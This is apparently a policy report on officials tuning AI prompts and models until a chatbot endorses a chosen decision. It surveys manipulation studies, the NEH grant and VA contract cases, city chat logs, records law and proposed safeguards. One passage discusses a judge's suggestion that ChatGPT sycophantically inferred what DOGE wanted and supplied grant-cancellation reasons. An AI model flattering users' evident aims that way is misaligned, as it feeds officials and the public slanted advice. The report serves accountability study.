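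The legal tests are a closer match because they require a reasoned verdict on a question with respectable arguments on both sides. The researchers chose cases on which judges had disagreed, so their figures probably overstate how unstable the answers would be on easy questions, but ministers mostly need backing for disputed decisions.

All of these legal tests also required a choice between two answers, whereas real advice can be hedged or conditional. A small change in how a model weighs the evidence can turn a no into a yes while barely changing its analysis. If an official quotes only the verdict, readers can't tell how close the question was.

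AlgorithmWatch came closest to a direct test on policy. Its two emails about AI regulation drew opposite advice for a centre-left and a centre-right politician, but two emails are too few to show how often that happens.

It is hard to say how much better current models would do. In the labelling study, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell from about 50% for the smallest models to 31% for the best, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Llama's risk was only five percentage points lower with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) than with 8 billion. Large recent models also resisted one-sided arguments much better than small ones. But improvements in the best models protect the public only if officials have to use those models.

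These experiments may also understate what a determined official could do. Baumann and colleagues tested a fixed list of configurations, and they point out that someone who kept inventing new ones would succeed more often. They also didn't rewrite prompts in response to unwelcome answers. Kosch and Feger (2025) call this kind of rewriting "PARKing", short for prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes, in *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper without data of its own.

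### Methods for correcting or detecting the problem

Setting the temperature to zero, the simplest precaution, did not stabilize answers in the legal test or reduce differences between configurations in the simulated surveys.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small number of human labels to reduce honest mistakes. Using only 100 human labels, with no model, produced false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Two statistical corrections reduced false effects to about the level expected by chance, but made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

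Those methods help researchers who want the right answer but do little to stop those looking for a particular one. They also rely on a set of correct answers, which a ministry asking whether to close clinics does not have. Limiting the choice of configurations worked somewhat better against deliberate searches. Restricting researchers to the seven best models cut the feasibility of a false effect from 94.4% to 69.7%, and requiring several configurations to agree reduced it further. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register every configuration in advance and report the results from all of them. Kosch and Feger also recommend registering prompts and documenting later changes, though their first advice is to avoid using language models for most data analysis.

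Cummins chose a configuration using half of the human data and checked it on the other half. In his first study, the chosen configuration matched the human correlation to within 0.003 in the first half but missed it by 0.38 in the second. In the larger second study, its match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The check can therefore expose a configuration that fitted by luck if there is enough human data, which is rarely available for policy questions.

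None of these methods can show from a single published result whether someone selected it. Baumann and colleagues describe the difference between honest and manipulated analyses as "virtually undetectable post hoc". Cummins recommends publishing the results of all plausible configurations side by side. In his second study, a reader who saw only the best configuration's correlation of 0.84 would not have known that the median was 0.58.

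## Records of officials using AI to support decisions

A published AI answer doesn't show how many others an official discarded, so evidence of configuration shopping has to come from prompts, logs and testimony. Some of this material has become public in the United States since 2025. It concerns cancelled humanities grants and a review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and it includes the chat histories of city staff in Georgia and Washington State. Sweden's prime minister has said that he asks ChatGPT for second opinions, but nobody can tell how he uses it without seeing the conversations.

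### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds books, research, archives and exhibitions. It normally awards a grant only after outside experts, its own staff and an advisory council have reviewed the application. Over a few days in early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The fullest account is the federal judge's decision in the resulting lawsuits, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

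President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, and to stop funding what he called "gender ideology". In the first review, the NEH's own staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to these subjects.

In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and made a list called "Craziest Grants".

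Fox then went back to the grants that staff had rated as not applicable, looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Cell references in the opinion imply that his spreadsheet held 1,162 of these queries. Fox didn't define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

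The wording made it easy to get a yes. Most work in the humanities relates in some way to a group of people, and the 120-character limit left little room to say that the connection was slight. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they gave insight into "Jewish thought". It also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

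McMahon suggested another explanation, that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Tests of sycophancy make this plausible, but the prompt itself stated no preference, and if Fox asked each question in a fresh conversation, the model had no earlier requests to draw on. Rerunning the same descriptions with DEI defined and "at all" removed would help show how much the wording mattered.

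Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the lists he gave to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and later testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare any grant whose explanation showed no link to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent out the cancellations under McDonald's name.

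DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40, or fewer than 3%, so ChatGPT's answers probably had little effect on which grants survived. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and another senior official said that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. DOGE seems to have used the answers mostly to justify decisions it would have made anyway. These justifications were for use inside the government, and the cancellation letter that McMahon quotes cites the president's agenda and the need to save money but never mentions DEI.

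### Whose judgement the answers were

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because DOGE had no legal authority to make them and because they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reported.

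The government argued that if anybody had sorted the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, reproduces McMahon's reply. She compared the argument to a television comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully checked whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense.

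By this reasoning, a deployer that chooses an AI system's configuration is responsible for the answers that configuration produces. An official may still blame the AI system in front of voters, but will find it harder to do so in court. However, the ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges.

The humanities case is mainly an example of officials replacing human reviewers with an AI system and asking it a very broad question. It also somewhat resembles opinion shopping among auditors, because DOGE disliked the answer it got from the agency's staff and took the question to an advisor more likely to give the answer it wanted. Fox's second review was meant for grants that staff had cleared, so it could add grants to the cancellation list but not remove any.

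But although DOGE hid where the explanations came from, it didn't hide the staff's view from McDonald, since the lists combined staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers. McMahon also describes one standard prompt, not a series that Fox rewrote until he got more yeses. On this evidence, DOGE asked a slanted question once per grant, which is bad practice but not configuration shopping.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

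The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces and pays them benefits. In February 2025 a presidential order gave it 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", his word for ones the VA could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and prompts and reviewed them with experts in AI and government purchasing.

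In the program's first pass, the model picked out facts such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it classified the contract as munchable or not, based mainly on whether the contract directly supported patient care. Lavingia also told the model to flag DEI work, "soft services" and anything the department's own staff could easily do. Like Fox, he didn't define DEI. He also didn't explain what counted as "core medical/benefits".

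The program showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department had already paid for. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth only thousands of dollars, and the correct figures were in a public database. The model also flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from patient care.

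The model mistakenly flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, even though it had failed to extract any information about the contract. The stated reason was that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. In effect, the model flagged any contract whose first few pages did not show its value.

Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made" and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He stressed that he knew others would check the list before anyone cancelled a contract, and said VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The department defended its use of AI on contracts as "a commonsense precedent".

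Unlike the humanities case, this one includes a sign that officials changed the prompt because they disliked the results. Lavingia told ProPublica that one section had probably come from a session in which he ran an earlier version and somebody at DOGE told him, "It's not being aggressive enough". ProPublica also found that every clarification made in response to a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly.

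An innocent explanation is that it can make sense to set a first screening to flag too much when people check every flagged contract. They will review the wrongly flagged contracts but may never look at the ones the screening missed. But that only justifies using the list as a starting point. An official who said that AI had found these contracts unnecessary would be relying on a tool that DOGE had apparently adjusted to flag more of them.

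The VA case probably meets the first condition in the definition of shopping for an endorsement, since the program's answers seem to have influenced its design. The second condition, concealment, is much more doubtful, because Lavingia posted the complete prompt on his personal page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. His account of the revision was also a guess. And DOGE wanted a longer list of candidates, not an endorsement of a policy it could quote to the public. The case shows how one-sided repair can begin, but it is not a full example of configuration shopping.

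### A city manager's 1,974 chats

For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, published in November 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent about 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments in the United States, asking for the chatbot conversations behind their rules and policies. Some governments refused, many never answered and a few sent screenshots, according to a French summary by Guillaud (2026) in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?*. The only official to hand over his full history was Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, who runs the city of about 20,000 people for its elected council. He gave Hsieh an export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

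In the early months, Spell mostly used ChatGPT to revise emails. By spring 2025 he was using it almost every weekday, and Kingsland had begun to adopt rules that ChatGPT had largely written. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) gives the example of an anti-discrimination policy that ChatGPT produced from a single prompt. The city passed it four days later and changed only the contact details.

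Spell sometimes contributed little, as with an ordinance on backflow, the reversal of water in the city's pipes. ChatGPT wrote a first draft, then offered to expand it into a full ordinance, add a fee schedule and write a staff guide. Spell answered "yes" each time, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The session took about three minutes, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. It included a $25 annual registration fee that the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge.

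Spell often accepted the first thing he got, including details he had expressed no view on, so this is close to the opposite of shopping. When Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell suggested asking GPT.

The most contentious example concerned data centres. In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT a set of rules that another Georgia county was considering and had it adapt them to his city. The council passed the resulting ordinance in March by three votes to none. It allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland doesn't have, and let the city manager waive a requirement on cooling systems. Before the vote, a council member praised the ordinance but admitted not knowing who had written it.

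Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and the city hadn't held one. Spell learned of this in April at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local group. Later that day, while writing to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law". He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. But he apologised in a public notice, which also said the ordinance needed more work (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

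That prompt is the closest the published accounts come to showing an official using AI to defend a decision. But Spell was asking for help with presentation. He didn't ask whether the city had broken the law, so he had no answer on that question to accept or discard.

Spell responded to the investigation by saying that ChatGPT isn't running the city and that people review every ordinance. He said the city will use a draft as written if it meets the city's needs. The AI Governance Institute adds that nobody told the council about ChatGPT's role before the votes, and that Kingsland has no documented policy on AI. The council could reasonably have wanted to know, but Kingsland used ChatGPT as a drafting aid, and hiding an AI's role in drafting a rule is a different failing from hiding AI answers that opposed the rule.

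### The Washington State logs

In 2025, two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, had similarly asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle sent its logs in instalments. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes most of the conversations as mundane. Staff asked ChatGPT to fix computer code, format spreadsheets, summarise meeting notes and improve the tone of emails. One employee in Everett wanted a letter in "the Mayor's voice" to sound more collaborative. These uses also count as drafting aids, although softening a mayor's letters can still affect how the public sees a decision.

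### No confirmed case so far

| Case | Main use of AI | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants | Replacing human reviewers, with a broad and undefined question | Final prompt, answers, emails and sworn testimony |
| Veterans Affairs contracts | Screening contracts, with instructions that officials apparently made stricter | Code, prompts and an interview with the engineer |
| Kingsland | Drafting rules and emails | One official's exported chat history |
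| Washington State cities | Drafting and office tasks | Chat logs from several cities |

As of early December 2026, none of these records shows a clear case of configuration shopping. The Veterans Affairs case comes closest.

The records differ in how well they could have shown officials tuning an AI until it endorsed a chosen policy. The humanities spreadsheet contains Fox's standard question and ChatGPT's answers, but it wouldn't include any other wordings he had first tried in a chat window. The evidence that DOGE revised the Veterans Affairs prompt comes largely from Lavingia's recollection, and without the earlier version's list, outsiders can't tell how many contracts the revision added. Spell's export is the closest to a run log, because it has his questions and the replies in order. But an export contains only what an account still holds, so it wouldn't show deleted conversations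 or the use of another chatbot.

### How the records became public

The humanities evidence emerged because the people who lost money could sue, and even then it took a long time. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. When McMahon temporarily halted the cancellations in 2025, she did not know ChatGPT had been used. In December 2025 she found the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. Had she accepted the first 27, she could have decided the case without learning how Fox chose which grants to cancel.

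A leak from the agency would have been unlikely. Secret legal advice on torture and war became public because people who knew about it talked to the press. At the NEH, McDonald objected to many of the cancellations but didn't know ChatGPT had been used, and the two men who ran the review had no obvious reason to reveal it.

The other routes depend even more on the goodwill of the person involved. Lavingia published his prompt and gave an interview. Spell gave a reporter nearly three years of conversations, including some that embarrassed him. Officials who share their records this way probably think they have little to hide, so their records are a poor guide to those of officials who refuse. In Hsieh's investigation, only one of more than 120 governments produced a complete chat history.

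The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that shopping is rare. If one official in twenty had shopped for an AI endorsement, a complete log from one official chosen at random would still show no shopping 95% of the time, and Spell was not chosen at random. The lack of a case also doesn't suggest that the practice is common. The logs that journalists have seen are full of emails, spreadsheets and first drafts, and many officials may not care enough about an AI system's opinion to look for a more favorable one.

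A lawsuit also needs somebody with enough at stake to bring it. Scholars who lost $60,000 grants had a clear injury and the support of large organisations. If the health ministry in the opening example used a favourable AI answer to justify closing its clinics, patients could object to the closures, but they might have no reason to suspect that the ministry had received earlier answers. Public records requests cost less than lawsuits, but they work only if the conversations still exist and somebody can retrieve them. Spell used a free personal-tier ChatGPT account, so Hsieh got the history from him rather than from a city log.

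## What governments must now record and disclose about AI advice

The Federal Records Act requires US federal agencies to keep adequate evidence of their decisions, and it largely determines whether an official's chatbot conversations still exist. The National Archives, which supervises federal record-keeping, explained how the act applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it to agencies on August 21, 2026.

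An agency can destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the Archives has approved. It needs no such schedule to delete anything else, so the definition of a record determines which deletions need an approved schedule.

### When a prompt or an answer becomes a federal record

Under the act, information an agency makes or receives in the course of public business is a record only if the agency preserved it, or should preserve it, as evidence of its actions or for the information's own value. Typing a question into ChatGPT at work therefore doesn't by itself create a record. The National Archives tells agencies to consider what they did with the material, for example whether they relied on it in a decision, circulated it or stored it in their own systems.

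A prompt is likely to be a record if somebody saved it in an agency system and either circulated it or used it for official purposes beyond personal convenience. An answer is likely to be a record if somebody saved it there and used it for official business. Answers the agency never acts on, "such as AI research results that are never used", are probably not records. The Archives gives the example of an employee who asks an AI system questions for a white paper, then changes the paper's focus and uses none of the answers.

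Several AI products can keep an audit trail, a log of every question and result, and some let the user switch it off. An audit trail becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it for something official, such as investigating an employee. Simply keeping one, even for all staff, doesn't make it a record. An agency also hasn't necessarily "received" a conversation that exists only on the servers of a service like ChatGPT or Claude.

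If an official copies a ChatGPT answer into a decision memo, the answer can be a federal record like any other text. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported that uses of commercial programs such as ChatGPT are probably not records, but this overstates the Archives' position, which referred only to the software.

The president's own chatbot conversations come under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act. In the autumn of 2026, two senior House Democrats were pressing for records of President Trump's chatbot use (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*).

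### Six attempts and one citation

Suppose an official at a US health agency asks ChatGPT whether to close rural clinics, and rewrites the prompt each time the answer opposes the closures. The sixth answer supports them, and the official quotes it in the agency's decision memo. The Archives doesn't discuss a case like this, so what follows is an inference from its criteria.

| Material | Likely status | How long the agency must keep it |
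|---|---|---|
| The sixth answer | A record, because the agency relied on it and circulated it | As long as the schedule for the decision memo requires |
| The sixth prompt | A record if the official saved it in an agency system and used it officially | Depends on the schedule that applies |
| The first five prompts and answers | Probably not records, because the official kept them private and the agency didn't act on them | No minimum |
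| An audit trail of all six attempts | Not a record unless the agency captures it and uses it officially | No minimum until then |

The best argument for keeping the first five answers is that the official acted on them, since each refusal led to a rewrite. The Archives also expects agencies' rules on AI records to document how the agencies form policy and to allow proper scrutiny by Congress, and a log of only the successful attempt does neither very well. A cautious agency lawyer might accept this argument and treat all six answers as records.

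Even if the refusals are records because they shaped the sixth attempt, the agency may still be allowed to destroy them. They look like "intermediary" records, which an agency uses to create a later record and can destroy once the later one exists. The agency might also class them as "transitory" records, which it needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for any financial or legal obligation. It can destroy those once it no longer needs them. The five discarded answers are therefore the most likely to disappear, and the agency could destroy them without breaking any rule. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what is a record, so the agency that wants to defend the closures would also classify the evidence against them.

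An agency that tunes a shared tool may leave a better record than an official who rewrites questions. The Archives lists algorithms, models and code written by or for an agency as likely records. It doesn't mention system prompts, but one that an agency writes for its own tool is arguably similar. If so, earlier versions would be harder to delete lawfully. They would show how the instructions changed, though not which answers led to the changes.

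The guidance also doesn't cover evidence for lawsuits. An agency that expects to be sued generally has a separate duty to preserve relevant material, even if the records schedule allows deleting it. That duty would help patients only if somebody threatened a lawsuit before the official cleared the chat history.

### The argument over unused answers

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI. Marcum (2026) also objected on social media that there seemed to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy.

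The Archives bases its position on relevance. The law has never required agencies to keep every document, and rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on reveal little about what an agency did. For example, Congress would learn almost nothing about the finished white paper from the early questions of the employee who abandoned her first idea for it.

Another possible defense of the guidance is the burden of keeping every exchange, although the Archives doesn't make this argument. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* cites an official who put the number of AI users across the government at over 3.4 million in May 2026. If each asked five questions a day, agencies would have to classify and store about 17 million exchanges a day, most of them about things like the tone of an email.

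The relevance argument works for abandoned research but not for configuration shopping. Hidden refusals become informative once an official quotes the endorsement, and the earlier calculation showed that they can turn it into evidence against the policy. A test based on whether the agency used each answer will tend to preserve the favourable ones and allow the others to be deleted. The burden argument is also weaker than it looks, because a duty to keep failed attempts could be limited to cases where an agency cites an AI answer in support of a decision, which would exclude nearly all of the 17 million.

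The Archives does recognise the value of prompts in one setting. When staff use AI to search for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), their agency may decide to keep the prompts because it may later have to give a court a sworn account of the search. The agency would keep those prompts to defend itself, and it has no similar reason to keep a refusal that only its critics would want.

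### Requests for prompts and logs

FOIA gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies. It has its own test for what counts as an "agency record", so a conversation that the Archives' guidance doesn't require agencies to keep might still be open to a request if it exists when the request arrives. FOIA doesn't require an agency to recreate records it has already deleted.

As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on officials' conversations with chatbots. In an article republished by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition (2026), media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes that a court would first ask whether the material is a public or agency record, and then whether the government has shown that an exemption applies. He thinks prompts and answers about public business should generally count as records. He expects most future disputes to be about poor retention,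 high costs and claims of privilege (summary reproduced in Reason, 2026).

The privilege for internal deliberation is the one most likely to matter. FOIA's Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold material that predates a decision and was part of the discussion leading to it, so that officials can speak frankly to each other. The Department of Housing and Urban Development cited this exemption when it refused to give Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, the prompts and answers it had used in drafting policy. DOGE also refused a request from the group. Colorado Springs gave similar reasons, under state law, for withholding its mayor's chatbot conversations from a television station.

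This exemption could protect the answers that a configuration shopper discards. Under federal case law, an agency generally loses the privilege for a preliminary document that it expressly adopts as its own position. In the six-attempt example, the agency might therefore have to disclose the endorsement it adopted but could still withhold the five refusals as part of its deliberations.

The purpose of the privilege applies less clearly to a machine. A junior lawyer may soften advice that newspapers could print, but publishing a chatbot's last answer won't make its next one more cautious. Disclosure might, however, make the officials asking the questions more cautious. Herresthal's model of hidden testing implies that some would stop looking for unwelcome facts if their opponents could read every query.

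### States that closed the logs and states that opened them

Josh Wood asked the city of Louisville, Kentucky, for the mayor's office's ChatGPT histories from January to September 2025. The city refused, and in November the state's attorney general upheld the refusal in *25-ORD-365* (2025). The attorney general treated the prompts as notes, which officials may keep or throw away as they wish, and the answers as preliminary drafts, because the city requires a person to review everything AI produces. Wood argued that typing into ChatGPT is more like talking to an outsider than to a colleague, but the attorney general's office replied that ChatGPT is a software tool.

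A city can thus help keep its AI answers secret by adopting a policy of human review, which most people would consider a safeguard. However, *“Preliminary” by Policy?*, an article on the case, points out that the attorney general's ruling relied on the details of Louisville's policy and did not exempt all chatbot logs.

Pennsylvania reached a similar result. The broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs, and the governor's office refused, calling the logs personal working papers and internal deliberations. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

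WITF did get one log, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on land-use reform from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and then to say whether other states had succeeded with such policies. Some of the material resembles passages in the governor's later housing plan. State policy requires a prominent notice, with the name and version of the AI system, even when AI generated only part of a text. The administration said that no notice was necessary because the summary "did not meaningfully influence" the plan. That may well be true, since housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms, but outsiders can't test it without the other logs.

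Other states are more open. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that in North Carolina, retention rules apply to both prompts and the records AI generates, and officials generally can't destroy either except under a schedule. Texas's transportation department released many of its employees' ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and Cascade PBS and KNKX examined the city logs released under Washington State's law.

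*GovChat* shows how much public records laws can reveal. The study used records requests to collect 3,216 chatbot conversations, dating from 2023 to 2026, from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. It classed 651 of them, about a fifth, as policy analysis, and also found officials delegating value judgements to chatbots. Policy advice therefore seems more common than the journalists' accounts of mostly routine office work had suggested. But the sample leaves out every government that refused to release its logs, and a conversation about policy needn't involve asking the chatbot for a verdict.

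The United Kingdom's rules are clearer than the American federal ones. The UK's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains them in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If a public body's staff use AI for work, freedom-of-information law covers both the prompts and the answers, provided the body still holds them. If the tool stores past conversations, the body must search it when a request covers them. The body should also move official material from the tool into its main records system and set a retention period. The ICO doesn't exclude answers that nobody used. The UK has an exemption for the formulation of government policy, but officials must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure.

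### A federal office that publishes its system prompts

The Office of Advocacy, part of the US Small Business Administration, speaks for small firms when other agencies write regulations. In December 2025 its chief counsel published six system prompts that its staff commonly use (Mulligan 2025, *Modernizing Federal Text Analysis*). The prompts give a language model instructions for checking facts, creating calendar entries, rewriting text, drafting replies, summarising documents and correcting grammar.

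The fact-checking prompt is the one most likely to affect an argument about policy. It tells the model to mark each sentence as true, false or uncertain, give a confidence score and a brief explanation, and cite up to three sources where possible. The model must rely on "reliable, mainstream knowledge", such as encyclopedias, government data, major news outlets and academic work. A reader can disagree with that choice of sources, or give the same instructions to another model and see whether it also marks a disputed sentence as false.

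Mulligan says that publishing the prompts lets other agencies reuse them and lets the public see how the SBA Office of Advocacy works. The office also invites agencies to adapt the accompanying computer scripts. But Mulligan goes too far in claiming that separate fields for confidence and explanation make the model's reasoning transparent. Those fields show what the model wrote about its answer, which may not reflect how it reached that answer.

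The report has other gaps as a check on shopping. It names no model and contains no earlier versions of the prompts. The calendar prompt contains a fixed date, Saturday, October 11, 2025, for working out words like "tomorrow", so it must be a snapshot of a prompt that changes. All six prompts are for general office tasks. None is for advising on whether the government should adopt a regulation, which is where an office with a mission to defend small businesses would have the strongest motive to slant the instructions. Still, publication evidently didn't stop the office from using the prompts, which weakens any claim that system prompts must stay secret to work.

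### Disclosure rules in four jurisdictions

Some governments must also publish facts about their AI systems without waiting for a request. In the United States, the main rules come from two 2025 memoranda by Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office.

The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), requires agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses each year. They must also share custom-written AI code with each other and release it to the public where practicable, with exceptions, for example if this would endanger the agency's mission. Stricter risk controls apply only to "high-impact" AI. The memorandum creates no rights for the public.

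The second, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, covers how agencies buy language models. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, user guides, a way to report biased answers, and a "card" summarising the model, system or data. They may also ask for the vendor's system prompts if they think they need them. Agencies have no duty to publish any of this information. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

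It also applies a presidential order's principle that developers must not build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Here the user is the official, so neither an official who writes a slanted prompt nor the developer breaks this rule, even if the public later sees only the answer.

An agency can also influence the advice it gets by choosing which model to use. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) cites Washington Post tests in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave ideologically neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of its answers. Frazier and Reddie found no standard federal method for weighing such differences when agencies buy AI.

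The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for "high-risk" systems on the providers that develop them, and fewer on deployers. The high-risk uses it lists include assessing welfare claims, asylum applications and exam results, but not advising a minister on whether to close clinics. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. Deployers will have to keep, for at least six months, any logs under their control that these systems generate automatically. The act also requires deployers to label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

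The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024, under government policy rather than statute. Departments must publish a record for each tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. This probably covers a tool built to plan clinic closures, but probably not an official's occasional questions to a general chatbot.

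Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force since 2019. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit, that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department must publish an impact assessment before it starts using such a system. The directive does not cover general advice on policy.

| | US budget office memoranda | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | UK transparency standard | Canadian directive |
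|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force; the purchasing memorandum lapses in December 2027 | Duties for listed uses facing postponement to December 2027 | In force as government policy | In force |
| Covers policy advice | Partly: the inventory is broad, but the strictest rules cover only high-impact AI | Generally no | Only if the tool significantly influences a decision with public effects | No |
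| Model named | To the agency, usually through the vendor's card | The public register names the system, but not necessarily the model inside it | Yes, in the published record | Not necessarily |
| System prompt shown | The agency may request it and need not publish it | No public duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Changes reported | Yearly inventory updates | Deployers must keep register entries current | Departments should update their records | Departments must update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change |
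| Failed attempts kept | No | Automatic logs may include them, for at least six months | No | No specific duty |
| Outsider can check | Can read the inventory and any released code | Can read most register entries; regulators can demand more | Can read the record but not rerun the advice | Can read the assessment; affected people get an explanation of their decision |

None of these regimes has an equivalent of the change report in auditing. Their updates cover changes to a system as a whole, so an official could rewrite a question fifty times without triggering one. They also mostly assume that the person who needs protection is someone the system has assessed, such as a benefit claimant, who knows about the decision and has a reason to challenge it. But Parliament and voters also need protection when a minister cites misleading AI advice in favour of a policy.

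If a British patients' group suspected the health ministry of adjusting an AI advisor until it endorsed a chosen policy, its best option would probably be to request the prompts and answers under freedom-of-information law. The ministry would have to search the tool for them, though it could argue that releasing them would harm policymaking. Officials would be committing an offence if they deleted the refusals after the request arrived to keep them from the group, but probably not if they had cleared the chat history a week earlier during routine housekeeping.

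## How each safeguard would work for AI advisors

The patients' group would have a better chance if the ministry couldn't delete its chat history. Parliament could require departments to keep all their AI exchanges for a fixed period and, if a minister cited an AI answer in support of a decision, to publish the relevant ones. Officials could still polish emails and ask idle questions in private. But if the health minister told Parliament that an AI analysis supported closing rural clinics, the ministry would have to show how it got that answer.

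An official who was determined to get a yes could try to evade the rule in four ways:

- rehearse on a private account and bring only the successful prompt to work;
- slant the question, for example by asking only how closures would help the budget;
- leave out inconvenient documents, such as the study of ambulance travel times; or
- describe every change that moves the answer towards yes as a technical repair.

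### Publishing the log and the share of configurations that agreed

Under a disclosure rule, the ministry would publish the configuration behind the cited answer and the run log for every question it had asked on the subject. The AI tool should write the log automatically, because an official who keeps it by hand can leave out the refusals. Each entry should include the time, model version, system prompt, question, documents, sampling settings and full answer.

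AlgorithmWatch recommends that staff keep a written record, which could accompany the log. One named person takes responsibility for how a chatbot is used in a piece of work, and notes what it contributed, what staff accepted and which other framings they considered. A second person checks the notes. In the guidelines' example, an official drafting a brief on traffic congestion first lists the affected groups and their interests without using AI, so that the checker can see what changed later. Unlike a bare log, these notes can show why somebody rewrote a prompt. But the checker in the example is the official's manager, and a manager at the health ministry might want the chatbot's endorsement as much as the minister does.

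Neither record would reveal that an official had tested the advisor privately beforehand, because the log would show only one question and one endorsement. The ministry should therefore also report how other reasonable configurations answer. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, in which they list the defensible choices at each step of a study, run every combination and report the whole range of results.

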